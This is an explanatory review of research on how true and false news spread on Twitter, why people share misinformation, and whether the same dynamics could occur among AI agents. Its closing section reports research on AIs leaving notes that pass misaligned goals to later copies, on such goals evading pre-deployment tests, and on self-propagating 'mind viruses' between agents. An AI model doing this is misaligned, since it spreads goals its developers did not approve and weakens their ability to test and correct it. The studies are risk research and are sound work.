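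Both the original study and the matched comparison depend on inferred retweet trees. DeVerna and colleagues used the original study's cascades to test how much the inference matters. About two-thirds of the cascades had no retweets, and those with a single retweet had only one possible shape. In the remaining 28,062 cascades (22%), researchers must choose between possible sources. All the findings about deep cascades come from this group.

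Vosoughi and colleagues had assumed that people retweet from accounts they follow. DeVerna and colleagues instead gave every earlier participant some probability of being the source:

probability = γ × follower share + (1 − γ) × recency share.

The follower share is the candidate's followers as a fraction of all the candidates' followers. The recency share is larger for candidates who posted the message more recently. γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each share.

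Suppose a user with 9,000 followers posts a rumour. Ninety seconds later a user with 1,000 followers retweets it, and ten seconds after that a third user does the same. The original poster's follower share is 90%, but their recency share is only 1% if the recency weight falls with the square of the elapsed time, one of the rules the team used. With γ = 0.75, there is a 68% probability that the third user got the rumour from the original poster, which would make the cascade a broadcast one step deep. With γ = 0.25, the probability is 23%, and the cascade is more likely to be a chain.

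DeVerna and colleagues tried both values of γ, among other settings, and a lower γ made cascades deeper and narrower. They don't claim that their method is more accurate than the original.

These tests make any claim about shape less certain, including Juul and Ugander's. An inference rule that builds every tree in the same way might hide a real difference between true and false cascades. The difference in size isn't affected, because it doesn't depend on the tree. The tests compared methods with one another, so they don't show that the gap between true and false news would disappear under a different method.

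### True news that nobody disputes

The selection of claims limits the result much more, because the study's "true news" left out accurate reports that nobody disputed, such as football scores. The journalism institute Poynter (2018) objected to headlines that reduced the result to truth versus falsehood. It suggested the clumsier but more accurate terms "fact-checked news found to be true" and "fact-checked news found to be false", and noted that Sinan Aral, who co-wrote the study, had confirmed that the sample didn't represent all news.

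An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters:

| | True stories | False stories |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10,000 | 100 |
| Spread widely | 100 | 5 |
| Rate of wide spread | 1% | 5% |
| Share of all widely spread stories | 95% | 5% |

A false story is five times as likely as a true one to spread widely, but 95% of the stories that spread widely are true, because there are so many more true stories to begin with.

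Now suppose fact-checkers investigate all the false stories but only 100 of the true ones, one of which spreads widely. In their sample, five of the six widely spread stories are false. Anyone who used it to estimate the share of widely spread stories that are false would get 83% instead of 5%, even though the sample correctly shows how often each kind of story spreads widely.

The rates could also be wrong. The 1% figure for true stories is right only if disputed true stories spread about as well as ordinary ones. Boudry, a philosopher, argues that some ordinary news spreads better than anything a fact-checker would examine. If a tsunami hit the Philippines, millions of people would learn of it within hours, and no fact-checker would need to confirm it. If ordinary true stories spread widely 6% of the time, true news would have the higher rate overall, but the fact-checked sample would still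 show the opposite.

Most ordinary posts hardly spread, however. The average cascade in Goel and colleagues' data, which covered links of all kinds, had 1.3 users, compared with 8 for the true rumours in the fact-checked data. The two studies collected their cascades differently, and Vosoughi and colleagues found many of theirs through replies, which favours tweets that somebody noticed. But the comparison gives little reason to think that disputed true claims spread unusually poorly.

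The sample of 169 rumours that students investigated only partly answers the objection, because a rumour-detection program selected the candidates. That sample would also lack reports of election results and earthquakes.

The selection also leaves out falsehoods so absurd that hardly anyone believes them, because, as Boudry points out, fact-checkers ignore them. Many of these probably spread very little, so including them would lower the average spread of false news. He still expects falsehoods to have one advantage among disputed claims, since someone inventing a story can make it as exciting as they like without having to fit the facts.

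### Exposure to popular articles

Choosing stories by popularity, whether or not anyone has disputed them, avoids part of this problem. For *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) took the most popular article from each of five news streams on weekdays between November 2019 and February 2020. The streams included mainstream and fringe sources from across the political spectrum. They sent each article to six professional fact-checkers within 48 hours. The most common verdict was true for 102 articles and false or misleading for 37.

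The team then found everyone who had tweeted a link to each article within a week, and counted all those users' followers as potentially exposed. This is an upper limit, since most followers would not have seen the tweet. The team also surveyed about 90 people per article on whether it was true, and used the answers to estimate how many of the exposed users would have believed it. If an article reached 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and 40% of the liberals and 10% of the conservatives surveyed believed it, the estimate would be 50 people.

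| | True articles | False or misleading articles |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 102 | 37 |
| Potential exposures | 492 million | 16.5 million |
| Potential exposures per article | 4.8 million | 0.45 million |
| Exposed and likely to believe it | 375 million | 5.8 million |
| Share of exposures likely to lead to belief | 76% | 35% |

Tokita and colleagues found that the average true article reached almost 11 times as many potential readers as the average false one. This doesn't contradict the Twitter result, because they measured reach and didn't estimate how often people who saw an article shared it. A major newspaper can reach millions of followers with one tweet, so its articles could have a large audience even if few readers share them. The choice of streams also affects the comparison, since the most popular article from a fringe source may have far fewer readers than the most popular one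 from a mainstream source.

The estimates of belief are rougher, because they assume that belief depends only on political ideology and that people scrolling through Twitter judge an article as they would when reading and rating it in a survey. Still, not every exposure to false news creates a believer. People likely to believe the false articles tended to have more extreme politics than the exposed audience as a whole and to encounter the articles earlier.

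### Facebook, Chile and Reddit

Friggeri and colleagues' study of rumours on Facebook is the most direct contrary result, since true rumours there had more shares per rumour than false ones. It also had a measurement advantage because, according to DeVerna and colleagues, Facebook's researchers could use internal records of which reshare a user had clicked on, although these left some doubt when a user had clicked on several. Counting whole rumours instead of single cascades doesn't resolve the conflict, since false rumours also spread more on Twitter when counted that way. The two platforms, or the rumours circulating on them at the time, may have differed.

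Even on Twitter, the difference in size may not hold everywhere. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) examined content about Chile's 2019 protests and COVID-19. In one of its comparisons, true content had an average tree size of 485 and false content 457, and the largest true tree was four times the size of the largest false one (14,237 against 3,570). False content still spread faster, reaching 3,000 users in about two hours, while true content took six. The study attributes the eventual growth of true content to very popular posts about COVID-19, which fits Boudry's argument that important accurate news can spread extremely well.

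By contrast, Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, cite a comparison of conspiracy and science threads on Reddit as a sign that the original pattern holds across platforms. But people who join a conspiracy forum differ in many ways from people who join a science forum, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy itself.

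### Stories that come back

A cascade records one episode of spread, but some claims die down and return months later. An earlier study of 17 political rumours found that false ones resurfaced repeatedly, while true ones appeared only once. Only four of the rumours were true, so the result needed testing on a larger sample. Kauk and colleagues collected 1.9 million tweets about 123 fact-checked stories, each with at least 3,000 tweets, and counted each story's peaks. A peak had to reach at least 10% of the story's highest daily count and fall at least a week from any day with a higher count.

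They suspected that ambiguity might matter as well as falsehood. Each story had a rating, x, from −2 (false) to 2 (true), with "mostly false", "mixed" and "mostly true" in between. They modelled the number of peaks with the expression

β₀ + β₁x + β₂x².

If β₁ is negative, false stories return more often than true ones. If β₂ is negative, stories in the middle of the scale return more often than those at either end.

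With only a linear term in the model, falsehood made no significant difference (β₁ = −0.16, p = 0.29). When a squared term was added, both terms were significant (β₁ = −0.31, β₂ = −0.36). The fitted curve is highest at x ≈ −0.43, between "mixed" and "mostly false", and the "mostly false" stories had more peaks than any other group.

The evidence is stronger for the ambiguity effect than for the falsehood effect. The ambiguity effect held when the team changed the thresholds for including tweets and stories. The falsehood effect was unstable and was no longer significant after they controlled for characteristics of the tweets and users, such as negative sentiment and follower counts. Even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation between stories.

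Kauk and colleagues suggest that people keep looking for information about a claim while they're unsure of it. They didn't test this explanation, and only 22 of the stories were rated true or mostly true. But the result shows a weakness in comparing only true and false news, because a claim that mixes fact with error may last longer than an outright falsehood. Vosoughi and colleagues left mixed claims out of their main comparison.

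### When people see a correction

The original study predates Community Notes, a feature that lets X users write corrections to posts and displays those that other users rate helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimated how each post with a helpful note would have spread without it, using a synthetic control built from comparable posts. The paper found sizable reductions in average engagement and also examined how the notes affected the depth, breadth and structural virality of repost cascades.

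This evidence is about corrections and doesn't establish whether false posts spread better than true ones to begin with. It does suggest that a false claim's advantage doesn't depend only on the claim itself, since the same post can spread less once a correction appears beneath it. A result from before Community Notes may therefore not describe the platform today.

### Emotion as an explanation

Emotion can explain why false news spreads further, but only if false news contains more of some emotion and that emotion increases spread. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* presents evidence on both points, using the same Twitter cascades. The researchers scored the words in replies to each rumour for eight emotions and for positive or negative sentiment, then tested how the scores related to the size of the rumour's cascades.

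| Language in the replies | More common for | False rumours with more of it had |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | True rumours | Larger cascades |
| Anger | True rumours | Larger cascades |
| Anticipation | True rumours | Larger cascades |
| Trust | True rumours | Larger cascades |
| Surprise | False rumours | Smaller cascades |
| Fear | False rumours | Smaller cascades |
| Disgust | False rumours | Smaller cascades |

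The two conditions conflict in every row. The language associated with larger false cascades was more common in replies to true rumours, so if these associations were causal, the mix of emotions would have limited the spread of false news. The analysis shows that the same language predicts different outcomes for true and false rumours, but it doesn't explain why false rumours spread further overall.

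The result for surprise also fits poorly with the novelty hypothesis of Vosoughi and colleagues, who cited the surprise in replies to false rumours as support for it. It may be only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the model scored emotions in opposing pairs, so more surprise means more surprise relative to anticipation.

Replies are a doubtful measure because people write them while a rumour is spreading. A cascade may attract different replies because it has grown and reached a new audience. The researchers describe their results only as associations.

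In *Anger makes fake news viral online*, Chuai and Zhao (2020) measured emotion in the posts themselves. They used a dictionary to estimate the shares of anger, disgust, joy, sadness and fear in the emotional content of 22,479 false and 10,000 true items posted on Weibo between 2011 and 2016. False items contained more anger and less joy. Angrier items also got more retweets after controls for followers, topic, length and other features, so both conditions for an emotional explanation hold in this study.

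In false items, shifting 0.1 of the emotional content from joy to anger was associated with 5.8 more retweets. When the anger replaced other negative emotions, the increase was 2.2. False items involved at least 53 users on average, so 5.8 retweets would be at most about a tenth of the average cascade.

The way Chuai and Zhao obtained their data makes it hard to accept their claim that this effect is causal. An official Weibo committee identified the false items after they had spread widely, while the true ones came from verified users, so the false items were more popular partly because of how they were selected. Anger might also make people more likely to report a post, in which case the false items that nobody reported could have been calmer. Verified accounts may also write in a more cheerful or restrained style whether or not what they post is true.

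They also surveyed Weibo users about their reasons for reposting 15 news items, and received 1,291 valid responses. Respondents said that managing anxiety and sharing information motivated them more to repost angry items than joyful ones. These motives could plausibly explain why anger might increase sharing, but the survey didn't record whether people shared the items.

The results fit Berger and Milkman's finding that anger increases sharing. They fit less well with the wider theory that emotional arousal increases sharing, because joy can also be arousing but was associated with fewer retweets.

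### What remains of the result

Among disputed claims on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, the false ones produced larger cascades. This holds whichever retweet tree is chosen, and it also holds in the students' smaller sample. The difference in cascade size could reflect a fairly small difference in how often people shared each kind of claim, and its cause is still unknown. The finding doesn't extend to undisputed news, and the evidence from other platforms is mixed. Even where people share false claims at a higher rate, accurate claims can outnumber them among popular messages if people post enough accurate ones.

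## Experiments on why people share false news

In experiments, researchers can find out whether people believe the news they would share, which records of sharing don't show. They can ask people whether a headline is accurate as well as whether they would share it. The answers might help explain why false news produced larger cascades than true news on Twitter.

### Judging a headline and sharing it

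In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,015 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter and said they would consider sharing political content. Each participant saw 36 headlines taken from social media. Half were true and half false, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge whether each headline was accurate and others to say whether they would consider sharing it.

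| Difference between headlines | Effect on "accurate" answers | Effect on "would share" answers |
|---|---|---|
| True rather than false | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Favours the participant's own party rather than the other | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

Belief does not fully explain why people share false news. Whether a headline was true affected participants' judgements of its accuracy more than nine times as much as it affected their willingness to share it. For example, 15.7% of Republicans thought a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests was accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it. Across all the false headlines that favoured their own party, participants were willing to share the headline 37.4% of the time and rated it accurate 18.2% of the time.

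However, many people who say they would "consider sharing" something won't share it. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study of vaccine and infertility claims in sub-Saharan Africa, 52.1% of respondents said they would share a false article on Facebook, but only 13.8% did when given the chance immediately afterwards. The 37.4% therefore probably overstates actual sharing. The difference between the two columns is more reliable, as long as people overstate their willingness about equally for true and false headlines.

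At the end of the study, Pennycook and colleagues asked participants how important it was to share only accurate news. The most common answer was "extremely important", which is hard to reconcile with how little truth affected their choices about what to share.

### What each explanation predicts

Apart from simple confusion about what is true, researchers have offered three main explanations.

| Explanation | Why someone shares a false headline | What should reduce it |
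|---|---|---|
| Confusion | They think it's true | Better information |
| Inattention | They don't stop to consider whether it's true | A reminder about accuracy |
| Social or partisan motives | They care more about pleasing allies or hurting opponents | Different social rewards |
| Habit | Seeing a headline and a share button triggers the response | Retraining, or a change to the site |

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe a model of limited attention that shows how the second and third explanations differ. In the model, people weigh only those features of a headline that they happen to be thinking about. Suppose a false headline flatters a user's party, which is worth 2 points to the user, while sharing something false costs 3. A user who considers both gets −1 and doesn't share. A user who thinks only about the party gets +2 and shares. For a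 more partisan user, sharing something false might cost only 1 point, so the total is +1 even with full attention. A reminder about accuracy would stop the inattentive user but not the partisan one. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

The explanations can overlap. Pennycook and colleagues think social media directs attention towards pleasing followers, so a social motive may make users overlook accuracy. Likes and comments may also turn sharing into a habit.

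### Reminding people about accuracy

Pennycook and colleagues tested the reminder in two experiments with 727 and 780 participants. Before the main task, the treatment group rated the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly to help with another study. Both groups then said how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines. The treatment group was less willing than the control group to share false headlines and about as willing to share true ones. The gap between willingness to share true headlines and willingness to share false ones was 2.0 times as large in the treatment group as in the control group in one experiment, and 2.4 times as large in the other.

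A third experiment, with 1,268 people matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, produced similar results. Rating how funny a headline was did not have this effect, so not every warm-up task produces the benefit. The reminder reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least plausible.

Two results count against the idea that people care more about their party than about accuracy. In the first two experiments, the reminder had a larger effect on headlines that favoured the participant's own party, where partisans should have resisted it most. It also didn't change how important participants said accuracy was, which suggests that it shifted their attention rather than their values.

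To estimate how much each explanation contributes, Pennycook and colleagues ran another experiment with 710 people. The treatment group rated the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. The researchers then divided up the false headlines that the control group was willing to share:

- 51% were headlines that people stopped sharing once they had to judge accuracy, which the researchers attribute to inattention (95% confidence interval 38% to 62%).
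- 33% were headlines that people still shared and believed, which they attribute to confusion.
- 16% were headlines that people still shared after rating them inaccurate, which they attribute to preference.

The 16% is probably a minimum. People who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they would in private, and the calculation counts them as inattentive.

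### The field experiment on Twitter

Pennycook and colleagues then sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart and Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Each message asked the user to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. The researchers randomized the date of each message, so they could compare what users shared in the 24 hours after receiving it with what users who had not yet been messaged shared on the same days.

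Fact-checkers had scored each news site for trustworthiness, from 0.02 for Infowars to 0.93 for the New York Times. The message raised the average score of the sites users linked to by 0.007, from a baseline of 0.34. That is an increase of 2.1%, or 4.8% when the estimate excludes days when users wouldn't have tweeted anyway.

The paper also reports that the message made users 2.8 times as discerning, measured as the number of links they shared to mainstream sites minus the number to fake or hyperpartisan ones. The ratio is large because these users shared the two kinds in nearly equal numbers to begin with. The gap grew from roughly 0.03 to 0.09 links per user per day (calculated from the paper's coefficient).

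The effect appeared in plain retweets but not in posts where users wrote something of their own. Plain retweets and other reshares without comment made up 72% of the data. This fits the inattention account, since writing a comment already takes some thought. However, the scores apply to whole websites, and under 1% of the sites users linked to at baseline were fake news sites, while 46% were hyperpartisan. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a reminder moves people towards more reliable outlets than that it stops them from sharing fabricated stories.

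### Replications and larger trials

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, published or not. The 26,863 participants rated how willing they were to share, and Pennycook and Rand rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| | True headlines | False headlines | Gap |
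|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

Prompts increased the gap by an estimated 72% and reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10%. The first figure is large mainly because the gap was so small without a prompt. If stated willingness matched the actual probability of sharing, and true and false headlines were equally common, prompts would raise the proportion of shared headlines that were true from 54% to 57%.

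The benefit varied considerably between experiments and was larger in samples recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, than in more representative samples. Combining several prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 16.5%, compared with 8.2% for rating a single headline, though the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), who were independent researchers, found a smaller effect in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* They repeated an experiment from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, in which a prompt had nearly tripled discernment, the gap between people's intentions to share true and false headlines. The first 701 participants showed no significant effect (p = .67). After the researchers added 882 more, the effect was small but significant (p = .017,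 uncorrected for testing twice). The gap was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it.

Ceylan and colleagues put discernment in the original experiment at 0.14 standard deviations for the prompted group and 0.05 for the control group. The prompted groups in the two studies were therefore equally discerning, and the results differ because the replication's control group did better than the original's. The improvement described as "nearly tripled" was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

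The relative effect is even smaller among people using social media. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* found in an experiment on Facebook Messenger that accuracy nudges reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.3 percentage points, a relative drop of 4.9%. Warning flags and suggestions of related articles, which platforms already used, had no detectable effect.

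Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, delivered the accuracy reminders as advertisements in two randomized trials. The Facebook trial included about 33 million users. Those who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share any in the hour after the advertisement. The Twitter trial had 75,763 users and showed three advertisements a day for more than a week. Active users who had shared misinformation before became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content.

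Reductions of this size could still matter if they applied at every step of a cascade. In the simple branching model, lowering a false claim's reproduction number by 5%, from 0.85 to about 0.81, shrinks its mean cascade from 6.7 shares to 5.2. Simulations by Pennycook and colleagues also suggest that networks amplify the benefit, because followers see better material and pass it on. But a reduction at every step requires the reminder to reach everyone in the cascade and keep working. Pennycook and Rand found no significant decline in its effect during a survey, but a survey lasts only minutes, and they say persistence and habituation need more research.

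### Habits

In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) argue that platforms train people to share without thinking. Likes and comments reward users for posting whatever gets attention. After many repetitions, seeing a headline in the familiar format above a share button is enough to make them share it, whatever it claims.

If this explanation is right, habitual sharers should pass on more news that conflicts with their own politics, which a purely partisan explanation wouldn't predict. Ceylan and colleagues tested this in one of three surveys in which Facebook users chose whether to share 16 headlines. They measured habit by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically". The percentages below are predictions from their statistical models for people one standard deviation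 above or below the average habit score.

| Headlines compared | Strong habit | Weak habit |
|---|---|---|
| True / false (200 participants) | 43% / 38% | 15% / 6% |
| True / false (839 participants) | 42% / 26% | 13% / 3% |
| Own side / other side, all true (674 participants) | 45% / 16% | 21% / 3% |

People with strong habits shared more of everything, including news from the other side. Whether they were less selective depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. In the second survey, the gap between true and false headlines was 16 percentage points for habitual sharers and 10 for people with weak habits. But habitual sharers shared only 1.6 times as many true headlines as false ones, while people with weak habits shared about 4 times as many. Ceylan and colleagues compare odds, which gives a result closer to the comparison of ratios. Ratios are also more relevant to spread, because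 they determine how the reproduction numbers of true and false headlines compare.

The second survey also varied whether people judged accuracy before or after deciding what to share. Judging accuracy first reduced the sharing of false headlines from 13% to 9%, but Ceylan and colleagues conclude that it didn't help "among the most habitual users".

Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 audit by a project that checks published psychology studies, found serious problems with that survey. The claim about habitual users rests on a test that found no significant difference between how much habitual sharers and others benefited. Both groups could have improved equally, which would contradict the conclusion. One of the four habit questions asked about reading news instead of sharing it. The "weak habit" group had a score of 0.87 on a scale that started at 1, so nobody could have belonged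 to it.

The auditors also noted that the researchers hadn't screened out careless respondents. Most people had low habit scores, so anyone who clicked at random would look like a habitual sharer who couldn't tell true from false. Ceylan and colleagues replied that the results barely change when the weak-habit group's score is set to 1, and that later studies with attention checks gave similar results. Transparent Replications did not rerun the survey and accepts that its findings could be true.

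Ceylan and colleagues' fourth study, in which the auditors found fewer problems, is better evidence because it manipulated the rewards. In it, 601 participants decided whether to share 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and withholding false ones, another earned points for the reverse, and a control group earned nothing. Everyone then decided, without rewards, which of 16 new headlines they would normally share.

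| Earlier rewards | Shared true headlines | Shared false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| None | 40% | 24% |
| For misinformation | 54% | 33% |

People rewarded for accuracy shared more true headlines than the control group and a similar number of false ones. Accuracy training therefore raised the proportion of shared headlines that were true without reducing overall sharing, which a platform that depends on engagement might find acceptable. The three groups gave similar answers about how much they valued accuracy, their politics and attention from others, so the training seems to have changed behaviour without changing goals. It's less clear that the training created a habit, because the test came straight afterwards and participants may simply have kept doing what the task had taught them.

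### Social and partisan motives

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, tested whether people's motives affect how they judge news. If partisans misjudge news only because they have seen different information, a small payment for correct answers shouldn't make them more accurate. In four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged 16 political headlines, and some could earn up to a dollar for getting them right.

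In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 correct answers and reduced partisan bias by 31%. Nearly all the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party. People rated 38% of these as true without payment and 52% with it. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines in the pooled data.

The payment had little effect on sharing either. Paid participants were slightly more discerning about what they would share in the first experiment, but not in the other three, and the pooled effect was only 0.10 standard deviations. This may be because everyone, including the unpaid group, judged each headline's accuracy before saying whether they would share it, so inattention was already less of a problem. It may also be because the payment depended only on the accuracy judgements, so participants could earn the full dollar whatever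 they said they would share.

The second experiment, with 998 people, was closer to the incentives of social media. Rathje and colleagues paid one group to identify which headlines members of their own party would like. This made participants more willing to share headlines that suited their party, whether true or false, by about 0.21 standard deviations. Adding a payment for accuracy didn't remove the effect. The result supports the idea that social motives drive sharing, but it doesn't rule out inattention to accuracy as a cause, since the task made people think about their party's reactions just as an accuracy prompt makes them think about truth.

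Paying people to be accurate may not work on unfamiliar claims. The title of *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* states a contrary finding. In the paper's first study, 350 workers on Mechanical Turk saw 20 short summaries of little-known, politically charged research, half altered to contradict the real result. Some workers earned a bonus for each summary they classified correctly. Rathje and colleagues used real news headlines, which people may partly recognize, so motivated participants had more knowledge to draw on. When a claim is new to everyone, people may have little besides their politics to judge it by.

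*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, gives motives more weight than Pennycook and colleagues do. It cites an analysis in which partisan motivation was the best single explanation of misinformation sharing. It also cites evidence that people knowingly spread false claims when they expect social rewards, although many hold back for fear of harming their reputation. Three of the statement's seven authors also worked on Rathje's experiments, so its assessment isn't entirely independent.

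Some motives for sharing have nothing to do with party or reputation. *No one is immune to misinformation* surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who were very concerned about misinformation. Asked why they had shared claims they weren't sure about, 38% said they wanted a second opinion and 37% said the claim seemed interesting. Although these people were paying attention to accuracy, their sharing put doubtful claims in front of others.

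### The sharer's goal and attention

None of the three explanations accounts for all the evidence. The reminder experiments show that inattention plays some part, but the effects in the field are a few per cent, so motives and habits could also play a large part. There is good evidence that motives influence which side's news people share, but weaker evidence that they make people prefer false news to true. The case for habit depends mostly on one training experiment.

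The experiments also don't reproduce the Twitter result. In the pooled reminder experiments and in every condition of the training experiment, people were more willing to share true headlines than false ones, even after being rewarded for sharing false ones. Researchers chose these headlines and showed equal numbers of true and false ones, whereas the Twitter data covered disputed claims that circulated on their own. The experiments can explain why being true gives a message so little advantage, but not why false claims spread more than true ones on Twitter.

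These experiments show that how readily a message spreads doesn't depend only on its content. If each share of a true headline reaches as many people as each share of a false one, the ratio of their sharing rates is also the ratio of their reproduction numbers. That ratio was 1.7 to 1 in favour of truth in the training experiment's control group and 2.8 to 1 after rewards for accuracy. A reminder raised it from about 1.2 to 1.3 in the pooled experiments. People can often tell true from false but don't use that ability when they share, so how much accuracy helps a message spread depends on the sharer's goal and what they are thinking about at the time. Whoever writes an AI agent's instructions can set its goal directly.

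## What must hold for transmissibility to outcompete accuracy among AI agents

The findings about people don't automatically apply to AI agents. The usual argument for expecting a similar problem is that agents pass on some messages more than others, and this selection multiplies the most transmissible versions. Wherever accuracy doesn't help a message spread, accurate messages become less common relative to more transmissible ones, even if no agent intends to mislead anyone.

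### Who has made the argument

Most versions of this argument are about goals and values, not factual claims. An early example is Kokotajlo's *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (2020), where a meme is any idea that people or machines copy from one another. Kokotajlo worried that AI systems would at first carry ordinary human ideas and seem perfectly aligned with human values. Once there were many of these systems, different ideas might spread, because ideas that do badly among people might do well among AIs. *Machines vs Memes Part 3*, written for a 2022 AI safety research camp, argues that power-seeking agents could pass this tendency on to others.

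Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* applies the argument to AIs with long-term memory. An AI might sometimes object to how its developer treats AI systems, and occasionally leave a note about it where later copies will read it. An AI with long-term goals has a reason to influence later copies, so those goals are especially likely to be in the notes. Tests before release could miss the problem because they can't reproduce a long deployment in which some notes survive and others don't. Redwood Research describes the risk as speculative, with no clear examples when the post appeared. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* describes more recent work on testing whether misaligned goals carry over through shared files and summaries.

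Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) give the fullest treatment in *Mind Viruses*. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. If each meeting transmits it with probability p, it tends to grow when agents meet more than 1/p others, which is the same as R = k × p exceeding 1 in the branching model. They got some mind viruses to spread in experiments and concluded that the risk is "real but currently limited".

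A goal such as "Persuade other agents to protect whales" gives any agent that adopts it a reason to pass it on, but a factual claim such as "The bridge closed on Tuesday" does not, whether it's true or false. Evidence that self-promoting goals spread is therefore only weak evidence that false claims would.

The forum post *Frontier labs need an antimemetics division* proposes introducing true and false ideas into realistic groups of agents to see which spread, and treating a model as unsafe to deploy if the false ones spread. It also describes the ideas that have spread among language models so far as "remarkably tame", apart from one incident at OpenAI.

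For false claims to gain on true ones among agents, the argument needs five premises:

- Agents pass on some messages more than others.
- The messages they prefer to pass on aren't mainly the true ones.
- Copies keep whatever made the original spread.
- Checking removes too few false claims to cancel their advantage.
- Nothing outside the network, such as success at a task, rewards true messages enough to make up the difference.

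### Differences in transmissibility

Agents probably pass on some messages more readily than others. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. Unequal popularity alone wouldn't prove this, though, because a claim could come to dominate a network of agents by chance. CNetS's *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* summarizes a model by Weng and colleagues in which no idea is intrinsically better than any other, yet competition for limited attention and the structure of the network are enough to make a few ideas hugely popular.

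Agents may also favour different messages than people do. They have no bodies, so physiological arousal can't make them share an article. But language models learn from text people wrote, which includes a lot of angry, moralizing and surprising material and people's reactions to it. They could have learned the human tendency to share such material without having the feelings behind it. Later training to be calm and helpful could weaken or reverse that tendency.

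### The link to truth

The argument as usually stated has a gap. If transmissibility were unrelated to truth, true and false messages would spread equally well on average, and the proportion of false ones would stay about the same.

Selection will favour false messages over accurate ones only if the false ones have more of whatever makes messages spread. This is plausible because agents that rewrite messages to get more attention, like people who invent stories, don't have to stick to the facts. But truth might also help a message spread. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were less likely to accept implausible claims than plausible ones. Every claim in that study was false, so it shows that plausibility matters but not whether truth itself does.

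Accuracy can also decline without any selection. A retelling can easily make a true claim false by changing a number or dropping a "not", but it rarely makes a false claim true. If 5% of retellings introduce an error, only about 60% of messages are still accurate after ten retellings (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### Exact and inexact copies

A retweet reproduces a tweet exactly, so whatever made people share it is still there for the next reader. An agent can also copy text exactly, but it often summarizes or rephrases instead.

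Suppose agents pass on a sensational version of a claim s times as often as an ordinary version, and the sensational detail survives each retelling with probability h. The sensational version gains on the ordinary one only if s × h is greater than 1. With s = 1.7, the detail has to survive at least 59% of retellings. If it survives only half, the sensational version gradually dies out even though agents pass it on more often.

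Papadopoulos and colleagues found that retelling often made an idea milder, and the milder version kept spreading. Many of the ideas that lasted included instructions to copy the text word for word. Exact copying would preserve the features that help a message spread, but also the figures and caveats of an accurate report, which people tend to lose when they retell it.

### How much checking is enough

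Suppose agents pass on false claims s times as often as true ones. At each step they check what they receive and discard a fraction c of the false claims, while all the true claims survive. The ratio of false claims to true ones is then multiplied at each step by

s × (1 − c).

False claims gain on true ones only if s × (1 − c) is greater than 1, where c is the rate of checking. The break-even rate is c = 1 − 1/s, and after n steps the ratio of false to true claims has changed by a factor of (s × (1 − c))ⁿ.

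The table uses s = 1.7, based on the claim that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted on Twitter. The last column assumes that half the claims are false at the start.

| Fraction of false claims discarded at each step | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps | Share of claims that are false after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 202 | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 5.7 | 85% |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.0 | about 50% |
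| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 16% |

A fairly small difference in checking decides whether falsehoods take over. They do if agents catch 30% of false claims at each step, but they become rare if agents catch 50%.

The value of 1.7 is only illustrative, because the 70% figure comes from people and doesn't measure how often those who saw a claim passed it on. If s were 1.11, enough to explain the gap in average cascade size on Twitter, agents would need to catch only 10% of false claims. Based on the pooled experiments on accuracy prompts, s would be about 0.86 even without a prompt, so true claims would spread more than false ones even if agents checked nothing.

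Real checks also make mistakes about true claims. If agents wrongly discard a fraction e of those, the factor becomes

s × (1 − c) / (1 − e).

With s = 1.7 and e = 0.2, agents must catch 53% of false claims to break even, up from 41% when e = 0. A check that rejects true and false claims at the same rate doesn't change the ratio, however strict it is.
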